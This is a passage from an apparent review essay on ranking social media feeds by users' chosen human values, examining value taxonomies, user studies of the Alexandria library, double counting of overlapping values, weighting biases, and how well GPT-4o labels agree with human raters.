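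Obi, Pant and colleagues (*Value Imprint*, 2024) built a taxonomy from academic papers instead of existing inventories. They wanted to know which values appear in the data that developers use to train AI models on human preferences, typically pairs of answers with a record of which one somebody preferred. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for the phrase "human value" and assigned each paper one value based on its main theme. They then grouped similar values and checked that each belonged in its group. This produced seven broad headings, designed to also fit values missing from the papers.

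Five researchers used the headings to label 6,501 examples from a dataset released by Anthropic.

| Heading | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the data favour information over social and democratic values. Their method probably exaggerates the difference, because each example receives only one label. If an answer gently explains a diagnosis to a frightened patient, the annotator must choose between knowledge and empathy. Obi and colleagues also analysed both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the shares describe what the conversations contain, which may differ from what people preferred. People often ask an AI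 system for information, and that alone could make the first two headings the most common.

The single label would be a serious limitation for a feed, since a post can be funny, kind and informative at once. The seven headings also reflect what philosophers write about, and do not include pleasure, tradition or achievement, which are all on Schwartz's list and common in posts.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on steering language models towards chosen values, discusses Schwartz's theory, moral foundations and the World Values Survey together. It notes that the survey's two main axes describe change at the level of societies. Adding those axes to a library for posts would repeat the problem with Hofstede's dimensions.

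*Do LLMs Have Values?* translates one framework into another instead of pooling them. The models match the survey's questions to Schwartz's ten values, then the researchers convert each answer to a number between 0 and 1 and describe each respondent by ten scores. A designer could treat Alexandria's sources similarly by assigning each of the 111 values to the closest of Schwartz's. The result would have a known structure, and the order of the list wouldn't matter. But "Adding humor" would probably fall under hedonism, together with food and holidays, and "Spam, Reposts, Bots" wouldn't fit any of the ten values.

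## What combining frameworks does to users' choices and to the ranking

Kolluri and colleagues ran two studies to find out whether Alexandria serves people better than a single framework. In the first, twelve people used one source list and then the whole library. In the second, 257 people used either one list or the library. Both studies show that people will use a long list of values, but it's harder to tell whether mixing frameworks helped or any longer list would have done the same.

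### Twelve interviews

Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Participants installed the extension with one randomly chosen source list, without knowing that a larger library existed. They re-ranked their own X feeds, said how satisfied they were and named any values they found missing. They then received all 78 values and compared the two versions. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the full library.

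Some participants liked having more specific options. Others had found entries in their first list ambiguous, and one said that some of the additional values "seemed more concrete". This is the best argument in the interviews for combining frameworks rather than just lengthening a list, because two theories may describe much the same idea in different words, and a user who can't make sense of "Transcendence needs" may understand "Helpful" immediately.

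If participants had no preference, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time. The preference is probably real, but its cause is unclear. Everyone used the full library second, after learning how the sliders worked and telling an interviewer what was missing. The library was also at least twice as long as any of the source lists. Nobody compared it with Schwartz's 19 values, or with the 54 values that Kiesel and colleagues merged by hand.

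### What people did with 78 values

Kolluri and colleagues randomly assigned 44 participants to the full library and 213 to one of the six source lists. Participants had ten minutes to adjust their values and look at the results. The researchers recorded the weights and asked which values were missing, but they don't report whether one group liked its feed more than the other.

Among participants with the full library, 31.8% set the least used value, "Committing" (promising to take action), and 88.6% set the most used, "Knowledge, informativeness". Kolluri and colleagues conclude that even the least used values received significant attention, and that people's preferences are diverse enough to require a large library.

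A group of participants who set every value could also explain these figures. The average participant set 38 of the 78 values, but the standard deviation was very wide, at about 35 percentage points. If 14 people had set every value and the other 30 had each set a quarter of them, the average and the spread would be almost the same. Those 14 people alone would give every value a usage rate of 31.8%. The published figures don't include individual totals, so this is only a possibility, but it means that a third of participants setting "Committing" is weak evidence that a third of them cared about it.

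"Restraint" is better evidence for a long list of values. Only 16 people set it, but 14 of them lowered it. People moving sliders at random wouldn't have agreed so strongly.

The extension also influenced which values people used. It showed full-library participants five values when they started, and each of these was set by 78% of participants on average, compared with 47% for each of the other 73. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that showing these five first may have affected what people explored. Participants with a single list went straight to it, so the two groups differed in how they were introduced to the tool as well as in how many values they had.

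People with a single list gave 84 answers to the question about missing values. Two researchers independently checked each answer for a counterpart in the full library, and both found one for 55 answers (65.5%). Their agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If both said "yes" equally often, they disagreed about roughly 16 answers and agreed that about 13 had no counterpart, so counting only the 55 is cautious.

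But almost any longer list would fill some gaps in a shorter one. The people who named the missing values also didn't judge whether the suggested matches were what they meant. For example, the researchers matched a request for "art and literature values" partly to "Imaginative", which someone looking for book reviews might not accept.

A fairer test would compare 19 values drawn at random from Alexandria with Schwartz's 19, using the same introduction for both. If people preferred the feeds they made with the Alexandria values, the length of the list couldn't explain the result.

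### Why the average weights fell

Value displacement is a fall in the weight users give a value when a larger list offers alternatives. Kolluri and colleagues found 18 values whose average weights differed between users with the full library and users with a single list. They describe 17 of these as displaced because their weights were closer to zero, or no longer clearly different from it, with the full library. The exception was "Adherence to Norms", which had an average weight near zero (0.06) among users with a single list and a negative one (-0.30) among users with the full library.

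The table shows seven of the displaced values. The last three columns describe the 44 participants with the full library.

| Value | Average weight, single list | Average weight, full library | Raised it | Lowered it | Left it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding humor | 0.72 | 0.45 | 50.0% | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| Self-respect | 0.59 | 0.17 | 29.5% | 13.6% | 56.8% |
| Freedom | 0.57 | 0.13 | 27.3% | 15.9% | 56.8% |
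| Equality | 0.50 | 0.07 | 36.4% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| A World at Peace | 0.62 | -0.02 | 38.6% | 40.9% | 20.5% |
| Collectivism | 0.40 | -0.10 | 34.1% | 43.2% | 22.7% |
| Spam, Reposts, Bots | -0.70 | -0.33 | 9.1% | 43.2% | 47.7% |

Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the full library let people choose more precisely. Someone who had only "Equality" may have used it to ask for several things, but with the full library could ask for "Broadminded", "Care, compassion, empathy" or "Tolerance" instead.

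A simpler explanation is that people had more sliders to think about and gave each one less attention. If more participants leave a slider at zero, its average moves towards zero even if nobody has found a better alternative.

Some of the results fit the simpler explanation better. Of the 16 values the researchers identified as having average weights clearly different from zero in both conditions, 14 had weaker weights in the full library. (The 16 don't include "Adding humor", because of the paper's mistake about the Weibo list.) The clearest case is spam, whose average weight halved even though the full library has no more precise way to reject it. The proposed replacements for Equality also had weaker weights than in their own lists, with Broadminded falling from 0.47 to 0.23 and Care from 0.41 to 0.30.

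Most participants set weights for Equality, Collectivism and A World at Peace but disagreed about the direction, so neither explanation fits these values very well. Nearly as many people lowered Equality as raised it, and their weights cancelled out. An average near zero can therefore result from strong but opposing preferences, and a platform that took the average of 0.07 as a sign of indifference would misjudge two thirds of its users.

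The disagreement seems greater than it was with a single list. When people had one list, the average weight for A World at Peace was 0.62. Weights can't exceed 1, so at least 62% of people must have raised it. With the full library, only 38.6% raised it and 40.9% lowered it. The introduction may have contributed, because it asked every full-library participant to raise, lower or ignore this value and Collectivism before they saw most of the others. People may also have reacted to their feeds. One interviewee got a lot of political posts after her first ranking with the full library, then worked out which values to lower to remove them. Someone who raises A World at Peace and gets a feed full of war news might likewise lower it.

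Most people also apparently set each slider to -1, 0 or 1, though they could have chosen weights such as 0.3 or 0.8. In the full library, a value's average weight is almost exactly the share of people who raised it minus the share who lowered it. For Equality, 36.4% minus 29.5% gives 0.07. Such a close match across many values suggests that nearly every nonzero weight was 1 or -1.

The statistical evidence for displacement is weaker than the individual p-values suggest. Kolluri and colleagues mention no correction for multiple tests in the preprint's comparison of the two conditions or in the published version. If they tested all 78 values at the 5% level, they would expect about four false positives. The strongest result, for A World at Peace, has a p-value of about 0.001. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which they used for their other tests, would require about 0.0006 for the strongest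 of 78 results, and none of the 18 differences would pass.

Eighteen is still far more than four, so the larger library probably changed how people set their weights in general. But the same 44 people appear in every comparison, so one unusual group could have produced many of the differences. The overall pattern is fairly credible, though it is uncertain whether the larger library displaced any particular value.

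Another reason not to read too much into the averages is that average weights across large groups don't describe how individuals behave, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) show in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*. (A value tree is a diagram that divides a broad objective into narrower ones.) To find out whether people replaced Equality with something more precise, researchers would need to follow the same people from one list to the other. The interviews did this, but the paper doesn't report the interviewees' weights.

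Kolluri and colleagues checked whether the extension's feeds matched the chosen values. They gave three language models the user's weights and the top ten posts of two feeds, and asked which feed the weights had produced. The models were right 71.3% of the time on average. The paper doesn't report separate figures for the full library and the single lists, though these would help show whether more choice led to a better match.

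### How similar values count more than once

Smaller weights don't necessarily have smaller effects, because the ranking formula adds up the weights of all the values in a post. Equality's average weight fell from 0.50 to 0.07 in the full library, but its three suggested replacements average 0.23, 0.30 and 0.13, so the four weights add up to 0.73. A post that strongly expresses all four values would get an average of 1.46 points from them, compared with 1 point from Equality alone at its earlier average weight.

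Combining frameworks with overlapping values leads to double counting. Suppose a user gives "Helpful", "Care, compassion, empathy", "True friendship" and "Wisdom" a weight of 1 each. A post about neighbours who cook for a sick friend gets a label of 2 for each of the first three values and scores 6. A thoughtful post about growing old gets a label of 2 for Wisdom and scores 2. The user weighted all four values equally, but kindness counts three times as much as wisdom in the ranking.

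The effect on a whole feed depends on how strongly the labels are correlated. Suppose k values have equal weights of 1, their labels each have variance s², and every pair has correlation r. The sum contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of r·s² each, so its variance is

k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s² = k·s²·(1 + (k − 1)·r)

With three values and a correlation of 0.5, this variance is 6s². It matters because a value can change the order of posts only if it gives them different scores. The table compares a group of similar values with one unrelated value that has the same weight and a variance of s².

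| Similar values (r = 0.5) | Variance of their sum | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s² | 50% |
| 3 | 6s² | 86% |
| 6 | 21s² | 95% |

The merge rule, which removes one value from any pair with a correlation of 0.6 or more, doesn't prevent this. It limits how similar two values can be, but not how many moderately similar values the library can contain. Alexandria has at least six entries about knowledge. The merge removed "Reinitiating humor" because it was too close to "Adding humor", so the library has fewer entries about humor than about knowledge.

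The difference would matter if a platform used the participants' average weights as its default. The average weights of the six knowledge entries add up to about 1.98, so a post that strongly expresses all six would score about 4. Those of "Adding humor" and "Cheerful" add up to 0.92, so a post that strongly expresses both would score 1.8. Yet these two values are among the least controversial in the library, since half of the participants raised each of them and hardly anyone lowered them. Informative posts would rank higher partly because the source lists had more names for information.

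Double counting can be deliberate. Someone who raises three values related to kindness may want a lot of kindness. But Alexandria makes it hard to tell whether a user intended this, because it suggests values similar to the ones she has already raised. If she accepts the suggestions, she can triple the effect of a choice she meant to make once.

Overlapping values can add up within a single framework too. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that weights "become additive" when a post expresses several values, and their example includes both personal and societal security. But Schwartz's list is shorter than Alexandria's, and a designer can use his circle to see which neighbouring values are likely to overlap. In Alexandria, the designer has to find the overlaps in the labels.

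People's own weights can add to the effect. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, which the researchers had divided into between three and six attributes. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was described in more detail, possibly because spelling out its parts makes them easier to notice and remember. This is known as splitting bias. In Alexandria, a user who sees six entries about knowledge may think knowledge matters more, and the formula then counts all six.

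### One kind of post at the top

Double counting can make the top of the feed monotonous. If a user gives more weight to several values related to kindness, posts that express all of them rise together, and the first twenty may all be about neighbours helping each other. The user may dislike this feed even if they like each post in it.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who curated news feeds especially valued a balance of perspectives when they moved posts up. One explained that a varied feed keeps people from being "constantly bombarded with one kind of content". Participants also weighed such values against their interest in engaging posts, and some looked for a middle ground. Neither a score for single posts nor Alexandria's "Diversity" label can capture this wish for balance.

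### Values of different kinds on one scale

A combined list also puts different kinds of things on the same scale. "Inner Harmony" is a goal for a person, "Power distance" describes a society, "Quality of Content" describes a post, and "Asking for clarification" is something people do in a conversation. Alexandria labels all of them from 0 to 2, and the formula treats a 2 for one as equal to a 2 for any other.

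Adding value scores together can misrepresent what a user wants from quality. A user who raises both quality and care probably wants caring posts that are well made. But with equal weights, a clumsy post that strongly expresses care scores 2, and so does a polished post about tax law. A designer could make quality a condition by multiplying the rest of the score by the quality label instead of adding it. A post with a quality label of 0 would then score 0 whatever else it expressed. Negative scores would need separate treatment, because multiplying them by 0 would move bad posts up.

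The labels also differ in how often they apply. A model can judge the quality of almost any post, but "Salvation" is relevant to very few. Raising the quality slider can therefore rearrange the whole feed, while raising the salvation slider by the same amount may move one post or none. The user can't tell this from two identical sliders.

Designers could give each kind of entry its own control. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes tools for Bluesky, such as Skyfeed and Graze, that let people build feeds from topics, keywords, emotional signals and authorship. A similar tool could offer care as a value, quality as a minimum standard and jokes as a type of content. Users could still mix broad values with narrow ones, as Kolluri and colleagues intend.

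### Conflicts that nobody has mapped

Alexandria's 78 values form 3,003 pairs, and the library doesn't record which pairs conflict. A user can raise both "Adherence to Norms" and "Challenging post" without a warning. Correlations between labels show which values appear in the same posts, but values that conflict in people's lives can still appear together, for example in a post about a hard choice between them.

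How much users would gain from a map of conflicts is uncertain. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether 47 people with all 19 of Schwartz's values set their weights in line with his circle. They correlated the distance between each pair of values with the product of the pair's weights, and found an average correlation of -0.15. They take this to mean that people tended to raise neighbouring values together and to avoid raising opposites. (The distance formula printed in the paper gives neighbours 1 and opposites -1, which would reverse the meaning of the result, so the formula is probably a misprint.)

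Even on their reading, the relationship is weak. Most of the variation in people's weights was unrelated to the circle, and a system that corrected users whenever they departed from it would often overrule a deliberate choice. A map would probably be more useful for explaining results to users, such as why raising two values has left the feed almost unchanged.

### Too many choices

Full-library participants set an average of 38 values. Even if they spent twenty minutes on this, they had about half a minute per value, including time for the introduction, reading their feed and waiting for it to reload. Few people could think carefully about the difference between "Cognitive needs" and "Knowledge, informativeness" at that speed. This may also be why they seldom adjusted the strength of a weight.

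Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' slider experiment found no significant rise in reported effort with more sliders. However, some participants felt overwhelmed by 19 sliders, and recognisability fell when participants changed several. Nobody has run the same tests with 78 sliders.

A long list can still be useful if people don't have to read all of it. One interviewee in Kolluri and colleagues' study preferred to scroll through the full library and pick what he wanted. Search and suggestions make this easier, but they also influence what people pick, as the five introductory values did.

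### Repairs for double counting

Scaling each user's weights so that their absolute values add up to 1, the most obvious fix, doesn't change the ranking, because it divides every post's score by the same number. A designer has to adjust each group of similar values separately instead. The table shows how several rules score the posts about kindness and wisdom, and a third post that gets a 2 for True friendship and 0 for every other value.

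| Rule | Kind post | Wise post | Friendship only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All weights scaled to add up to 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average within each group | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Highest label within each group | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Group sum divided by √6 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

Dividing by √6 gives the kindness group the same variance as a single value, so kindness and wisdom have about equal influence on the order of the feed. But this rule and the average both penalise a post that expresses only one kind of kindness. Taking the highest of the three label scores avoids that and suits near-synonyms best. It is also more sensitive to mistakes, because one wrong label gives a post full credit. If the model wrongly assigned each of the three labels to 10% of unkind posts, and these mistakes were independent, about 27% of unkind posts would receive at least one.

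Another option is to let users weight groups of values first, then the individual values within them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest grouping values that people often want together, but they haven't tested this. Experiments on value trees suggest that grouping would introduce its own bias. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report earlier findings that an attribute receives more weight when it appears at a higher level of the tree. If "Kindness" became a heading while "Wisdom" stayed inside another group, users could give kindness more weight because of its position.

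*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that these biases arise because people start by giving equal weight to everything in a group and then adjust too little towards what they really prefer. The researchers asked employees of an electric utility to weight environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system, once as a flat list and once in groups. The two sets of weights supported this explanation, and the researchers used them to estimate unbiased weights as a possible correction.

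A platform could try the same method, but each user would have to set every weight twice. The correction also assumes that people divide a fixed amount of weight among the options, which Alexandria doesn't ask them to do. Changing the sliders to work that way might increase the bias. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* identifies scaling the weights to a fixed total as itself a source of bias, because people's answers mainly reflect the order of their preferences and only partly their strength. Someone who considers kindness and wisdom equally important gives each 50%. If the designer then splits kindness into three entries and the same person rates all four entries equally, the combined weight of kindness rises to 75%.

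Weber and colleagues found somewhat less bias when they inferred weights from people's judgements of whole options. A social media platform could do something equivalent by showing users two versions of their feed, asking which they prefer, and estimating the weights from their choices. Users wouldn't need to know how many entries the library has for kindness. But they would have to compare a lot of feeds before the system could estimate 78 weights, and it might be impossible to separate the weights of two values that nearly always appear together.

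## Whether people and models agree on the values in a post

Every way of setting or correcting the weights assumes that the labels are right. If a model gives a post 5 for caring and its readers see no caring in it, no choice of weights will correct the error. Research teams with several members in common have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about the labels. Jahanbakhsh et al. and Kolluri et al. found that a model's labels come closer to readers' average judgement than one person's labels do. In *Whose Values?*, Ziv Epstein et al. found that people agree little about the values in a post, and agree even less with GPT-4o. The findings rest partly on the same data, because Jahanbakhsh et al. checked their labels against annotations from Epstein's team.

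### How 1,079 people labelled the posts

Epstein and colleagues started with 265,442 posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans. They kept public posts in English and had GPT-4o remove any that were unsuitable for work or hard to understand on their own. GPT-4o rejected 37% of the posts it checked because they were too hard to understand, so the raters saw the clearer part of people's feeds. Readers of an ordinary feed may disagree more about which values a post expresses.

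GPT-4o also gave each post a rough label from 0 to 6 for each of Schwartz's 19 values. For each user and value, the researchers looked for a post labelled 4 or more, so that rare values would appear often enough to study. This left 5,211 posts with ratings.

The raters were 1,079 other Americans, who each rated 30 posts. This produced 32,370 annotations, each covering all 19 values, and a typical post had six raters. Raters first practised on four invented posts, and anyone who then misjudged three or more of four test posts had to stop.

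Rating 19 values in 30 posts would take 570 questions, so the researchers used the hierarchy in Schwartz's theory to skip most of them. A rater first judged whether a post expressed outcomes for oneself or for others. If she saw either, she moved on to the broad groups on that side, such as self-transcendence, and then to the values, such as caring and tolerance, within any group she found in the post. Every value she didn't reach counted as 0.

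This saves time, but one early difference between readers can lead to many more. In one of the paper's examples, an American football player thanks a teacher from his primary school. One reader saw caring and dependability in the post, and another saw a story about the player's success. A reader who saw only the success story and never opened the branch for values concerning others would give 0 to caring, dependability and every other value on that branch.

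### What the agreement figures measure

The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two readers rank the 19 values in a single post, from most to least strongly expressed. It is 1 if the two rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one reverses the other.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| A reader and GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
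| A reader and one other reader | 0.201 |
| A reader and the average of the post's other readers | 0.260 |
| A reader and GPT-4o trained on readers' averages | 0.294 |
| A reader and a model adjusted to that reader | 0.334 |

Measuring agreement by correlation makes the figures low. Suppose one reader gives a post 1 for humility and 0 for everything else, while another gives it 1 for caring and 0 for everything else. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is just below 0. If both give 0 to everything, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers leave the case out. The correlation is also undefined if only one of them gives all zeros, which can be a real disagreement. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the figures with one another rather than reading them as absolute scores.

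A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other because averaging removes individual quirks. Two readers each have their own, whereas a model trained on averages has learned from judgements in which many of the quirks cancel out. If readers differed only by random variation around a shared judgement, the correlation between one reader and the perfect average would be roughly the square root of the correlation between two readers:

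√0.201 ≈ 0.45

Rank correlations follow this rule only approximately. But it suggests that a model at 0.294 still misses much of what readers have in common.

Readers' own values and politics help predict some of the disagreement. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. Republicans were more likely than others to see hedonism, humility and the preservation of nature, among other values. A user who raises the achievement slider may therefore see achievement in posts where the average reader sees none, and a feed that uses average labels would rank those posts too low for her.

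The wording may add to the confusion. Some of the questions were about how much a post "reflects" a value, and people can reasonably differ on whether an attack on tradition reflects tradition. GPT-4o was instructed to count both support and opposition for the rough labels, whereas Jahanbakhsh and colleagues count only support.

### How a model can beat a reader without being useful

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a different measure, the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the gap between a label and a reference label. They took about 4,500 of the posts, each with at least four readers, and compared GPT-4o's labels with the readers' average. The MAE was 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 6. They then calculated how far a single reader was from the others:

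reader's error = (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ|

Here n is the number of readers, rᵢ is the label from reader i, and r̄₋ᵢ is the average label from the other readers. The result was 1.07, so GPT-4o was closer to the average than a typical reader was.

A low MAE doesn't guarantee useful labels. Suppose readers' average label for tradition is 0 for eight posts and 5 for two others. A program that always answers 0 is wrong by 5 twice, so its MAE is 1.0. A careful rater gives both traditional posts a 5 but also gives 2 to six of the others, so her MAE is 1.2. The program has the lower MAE, but its labels can't rank the posts because all ten tie. The rater's labels put the two traditional posts first, and their rank correlation with the average is 0.79.

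The real data have the same problem. A program that always answers 0 has an MAE equal to readers' average rating. Epstein and colleagues list average ratings for each value, with separate figures for posts whose rough label was 4 or more. If one post in 19 reached that level for each value, the overall average is about 0.77.

| Value | MAE of one reader | MAE of GPT-4o | MAE of always answering 0 (estimate) |
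|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Preservation of nature | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Stimulation | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Caring | 1.62 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Humility | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| All 19 values | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

A program that never looked at the posts would probably have beaten both GPT-4o and the human readers. The estimates would rise if more posts had high rough labels, especially the one for nature, but that share would have to exceed a quarter before GPT-4o's overall figure became the lowest. (Jahanbakhsh and colleagues name stimulation, hedonism and achievement as the values on which a reader beat GPT-4o. Their table shows personal security in place of hedonism.)

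GPT-4o's labels are still somewhat informative. Readers gave significantly higher ratings to posts with high rough labels for 18 of the 19 values, whereas a constant 0 could not distinguish between posts at all. The comparison only shows that MAE is a poor test when most labels are 0.

A better test squares each gap, averages the squares and takes the square root, so missing a 5 raises the error much more than wrongly giving a 2. In the ten-post example, this root mean squared error is 2.2 for the program and 1.5 for the careful rater, so the careful rater correctly scores better. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report 1.45 for GPT-4o and 1.74 for a single reader, which is stronger evidence for their labels than the MAE.

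Beating a single reader is still a weak test. If each post had six readers whose differences were independent, a predictor that knew the average opinion of all possible readers would score about 0.65. GPT-4o's score is much closer to the single reader's than to 0.65.

The two teams' results are compatible. On average, GPT-4o's labels are a little closer to the average judgement than one reader's are. But within a post, two readers order the values more similarly than GPT-4o and a reader do. A feed ranked by one value needs to put posts in the right order for that value, and neither result measures this directly. The recognisability experiment with single values comes closer to testing it.

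### Twelve of Alexandria's values

Kolluri and colleagues tested two randomly chosen values from each of their six source lists. For each value, they took about 30 posts, split evenly among those GPT-4o-mini had labelled 0, 1 and 2, and asked five people to rate them. They counted the model as accurate when its label matched the rounded human average on whether the value was present at all.

| Value | Accuracy | MAE of GPT-4o-mini | MAE of one reader |
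|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and physiological needs | 100% | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| National security | 87.5% | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Care, compassion, empathy | 87.1% | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Diversity | 80.0% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Spam, Reposts, Bots | 74.2% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Restraint | 68.8% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Average of all 12 | 81.2% | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The model was closer to the average than a single reader was for 10 of the 12 values, all except restraint and diversity. Because the sample was balanced, a model that always answered 0 would do badly, which makes this result more convincing than it would be on a sample of mostly zeros. But the sample was balanced using the model's own labels, so the accuracy figures don't show how often the model would be right in an ordinary feed, where many of these values are rare.

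The paper's table appears to swap the columns for precision (the share of the model's positive labels that people confirmed) and recall (the share of people's positive labels that the model found). As printed, the spam figures imply that the model found spam in nearly every post, which is impossible if a third of the posts had a model label of 0. If the columns are exchanged, the readers' rounded average counted nearly every post as spam. A rule that called everything spam would then have been over 95% accurate, compared with 74.2% for the model.

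The readers probably didn't believe that the whole feed was spam. If five people choose 0, 1 or 2 at random, the average gap between one answer and the mean of the other four is 0.77. The readers' figure for spam was 0.79, so their answers were about as far apart as random guesses. Random answers also average about 1, which counts as "present". The cause may be Alexandria's faulty definition of spam. Whatever the cause, comparing a model with this average is a poor test of whether it can recognise spam.

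### Arguments, news and manifestos

The ValueEval competitions tested many systems on the same texts, using Schwartz's values or the taxonomy that Kiesel and colleagues built on them. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes the first competition's 9,324 arguments, which came from religious texts, political discussions, editorials and other sources. Three crowdworkers annotated each argument, and their agreement was only moderate, with an alpha of 0.49 (Kiesel, 2023, slides for *Task 4. ValueEval*). By comparison, the two members of Jia's team who rated political posts reached 0.895.

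Kiesel et al. report that the best F1 score was 0.87 for nature and above 0.70 for three more of the 20 categories. For stimulation, hedonism, face and humility, no system exceeded 0.39. Overall scores were also modest. *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023) describes one entry that scored 0.48, compared with 0.42 for the baseline. The entry's most successful component compared each argument with a written description of each value, so it depended on good definitions, as the labelling prompts for feeds do.

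The 2024 competition used single sentences instead of arguments. Touché supplied 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, 2,648 texts in all, in English and eight other languages, and experts annotated them. Systems had to detect which of Schwartz's 19 values a sentence referred to and whether it described the value as attained or constrained. The second task addresses an ambiguity in the feed labels. "The new law protects the river" and "The new law lets factories poison the river" both refer to nature, but only the first describes it as protected.

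Yunis's system could find at most one value in each text, but it came second at detecting values and first at the attainment task. This suggests that a single value was a good enough guess for most sentences in the test. The same limit would be damaging in a feed, because a post is often longer than a sentence and the scoring formula depends on trade-offs between several values.

### Which values are easier to recognise

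Preservation of nature does well in every test that includes it. It had the highest F1 score in the arguments, and users recognised feeds ranked by it in at least 90% of trials. In the data from Epstein and colleagues, readers gave nature an average of 3.08 in posts where GPT-4o's rough label was 4 or more and 0.47 in other posts, the widest gap for any value. Biological needs and national security also had good results, probably because food, shelter and national defence, like nature, have distinctive vocabulary and photographs.

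Readers and GPT-4o agreed least on humility. Readers rated it 1.43 in posts that GPT-4o had roughly labelled as high in humility and 1.35 in other posts, a difference that could be chance. A humble person avoids drawing attention to themselves, which is hard to show in a public post. One example post reminds people that not every disability is visible. All the raters saw universal concern in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility, which some saw because they took the post as a reminder to be humble when judging others.

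Readers disagreed about caring as much as about any other value, but posts with high rough labels still received much higher ratings (2.55 against 1.24). People may agree that a post relates to caring but disagree about how much. That matters less for a ranking than disagreement about which posts express caring.

Disagreement about a value can also be low because readers rarely see it in posts. Epstein and colleagues list personal security among the values that people agree on most, because the average gap between readers' ratings was only about 0.4. But the average rating was about 0.23, so the gap can't be much larger than 0.46, and it would reach that limit only if no two readers ever saw personal security in the same post. The actual gap in the table of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues is 0.46, so readers hardly ever saw the value in the same post and mostly agreed that it was absent.

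The branching questions may be partly responsible. Schwartz's theory places personal security in the conservation group, on the side of outcomes for others. A rater who read a post about the author's own safety therefore probably had to say that it concerned other people before she could rate it for personal security.

A designer can't use these results to choose between lists of values, because the scores aren't comparable. GPT-4o's MAE for Schwartz's values is 16% of the length of its scale, while GPT-4o-mini's for Alexandria's values is 22%, which seems to favour Schwartz. The order reverses when each MAE is given as a percentage of a single reader's error, with GPT-4o at 89% and GPT-4o-mini at 74%. The models, prompts and posts also differ.

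F1 scores depend on how common a value is. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the texts that express a value and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Its F1 is 0.85 if the value appears in 40% of texts, but 0.47 if it appears in 3%. Hedonism's low score in the competition may therefore mean only that few arguments appeal to pleasure. On X, hedonism was the strongest value in people's feeds, and GPT-4o detected it fairly well. To compare two lists of values properly, researchers would have to use the same readers, model, posts and scale for both. They would then have to check how well each list's labels predict which posts a reader would put first.

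### Readers from other countries

There is little direct evidence on cultural bias in value labels. All the raters in *Whose Values?* and those who checked Alexandria's labels were American. The organisers of ValueEval raised the share of arguments from outside the United States from 5% to 20%, but the annotators all had a Western background, according to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025).

These studies can't show how well a model's labels would suit readers outside the United States. A post about a man who has moved his elderly parents into his home might express exceptional caring to one reader and an ordinary duty to another. A model trained on Americans' average ratings learns to interpret the post as Americans typically do. Training raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with American readers from 0.165 to 0.294, but it could also lower the model's agreement with readers in another country.

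Even within the United States, the labels may work better for some groups than others. When Epstein and colleagues adjusted the labels to individual readers, the labels improved more for men and Republicans than for other readers. The average labels may have suited these groups less well, but their ratings may also have been easier to predict.

Teams annotated the 2024 ValueEval texts in their own languages, so researchers could check whether a model makes more mistakes in some languages than in others. But each team read different texts, so a difference could come from the language, the topics or the team. For a clearer test, people in several countries could rate translations of the same few hundred posts, and researchers could then measure whether the model's labels are consistently closer to one country's average ratings.

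### Averaging readers or modelling each one

If readers disagree, a designer can treat their average as the right label or predict what each reader would see. Averaging is simpler, because everybody gets the same label for each value and anyone can inspect it. It also works fairly well. Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the average labels for the 600 posts whose readers agreed most, and the model agreed with individual readers about as well as the average of eight or more other people did. Its mean absolute error was 0.76, compared with 1.11 for a single reader.

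However, an average can hide disagreement among readers. If five readers rate a post 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 for caring, the average is 2.4. Ratings of 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6 give the same average, though none of those readers would call the post mildly caring. The ranking treats both posts the same, even though a user who asked for caring content would find the second either exactly right or out of place.

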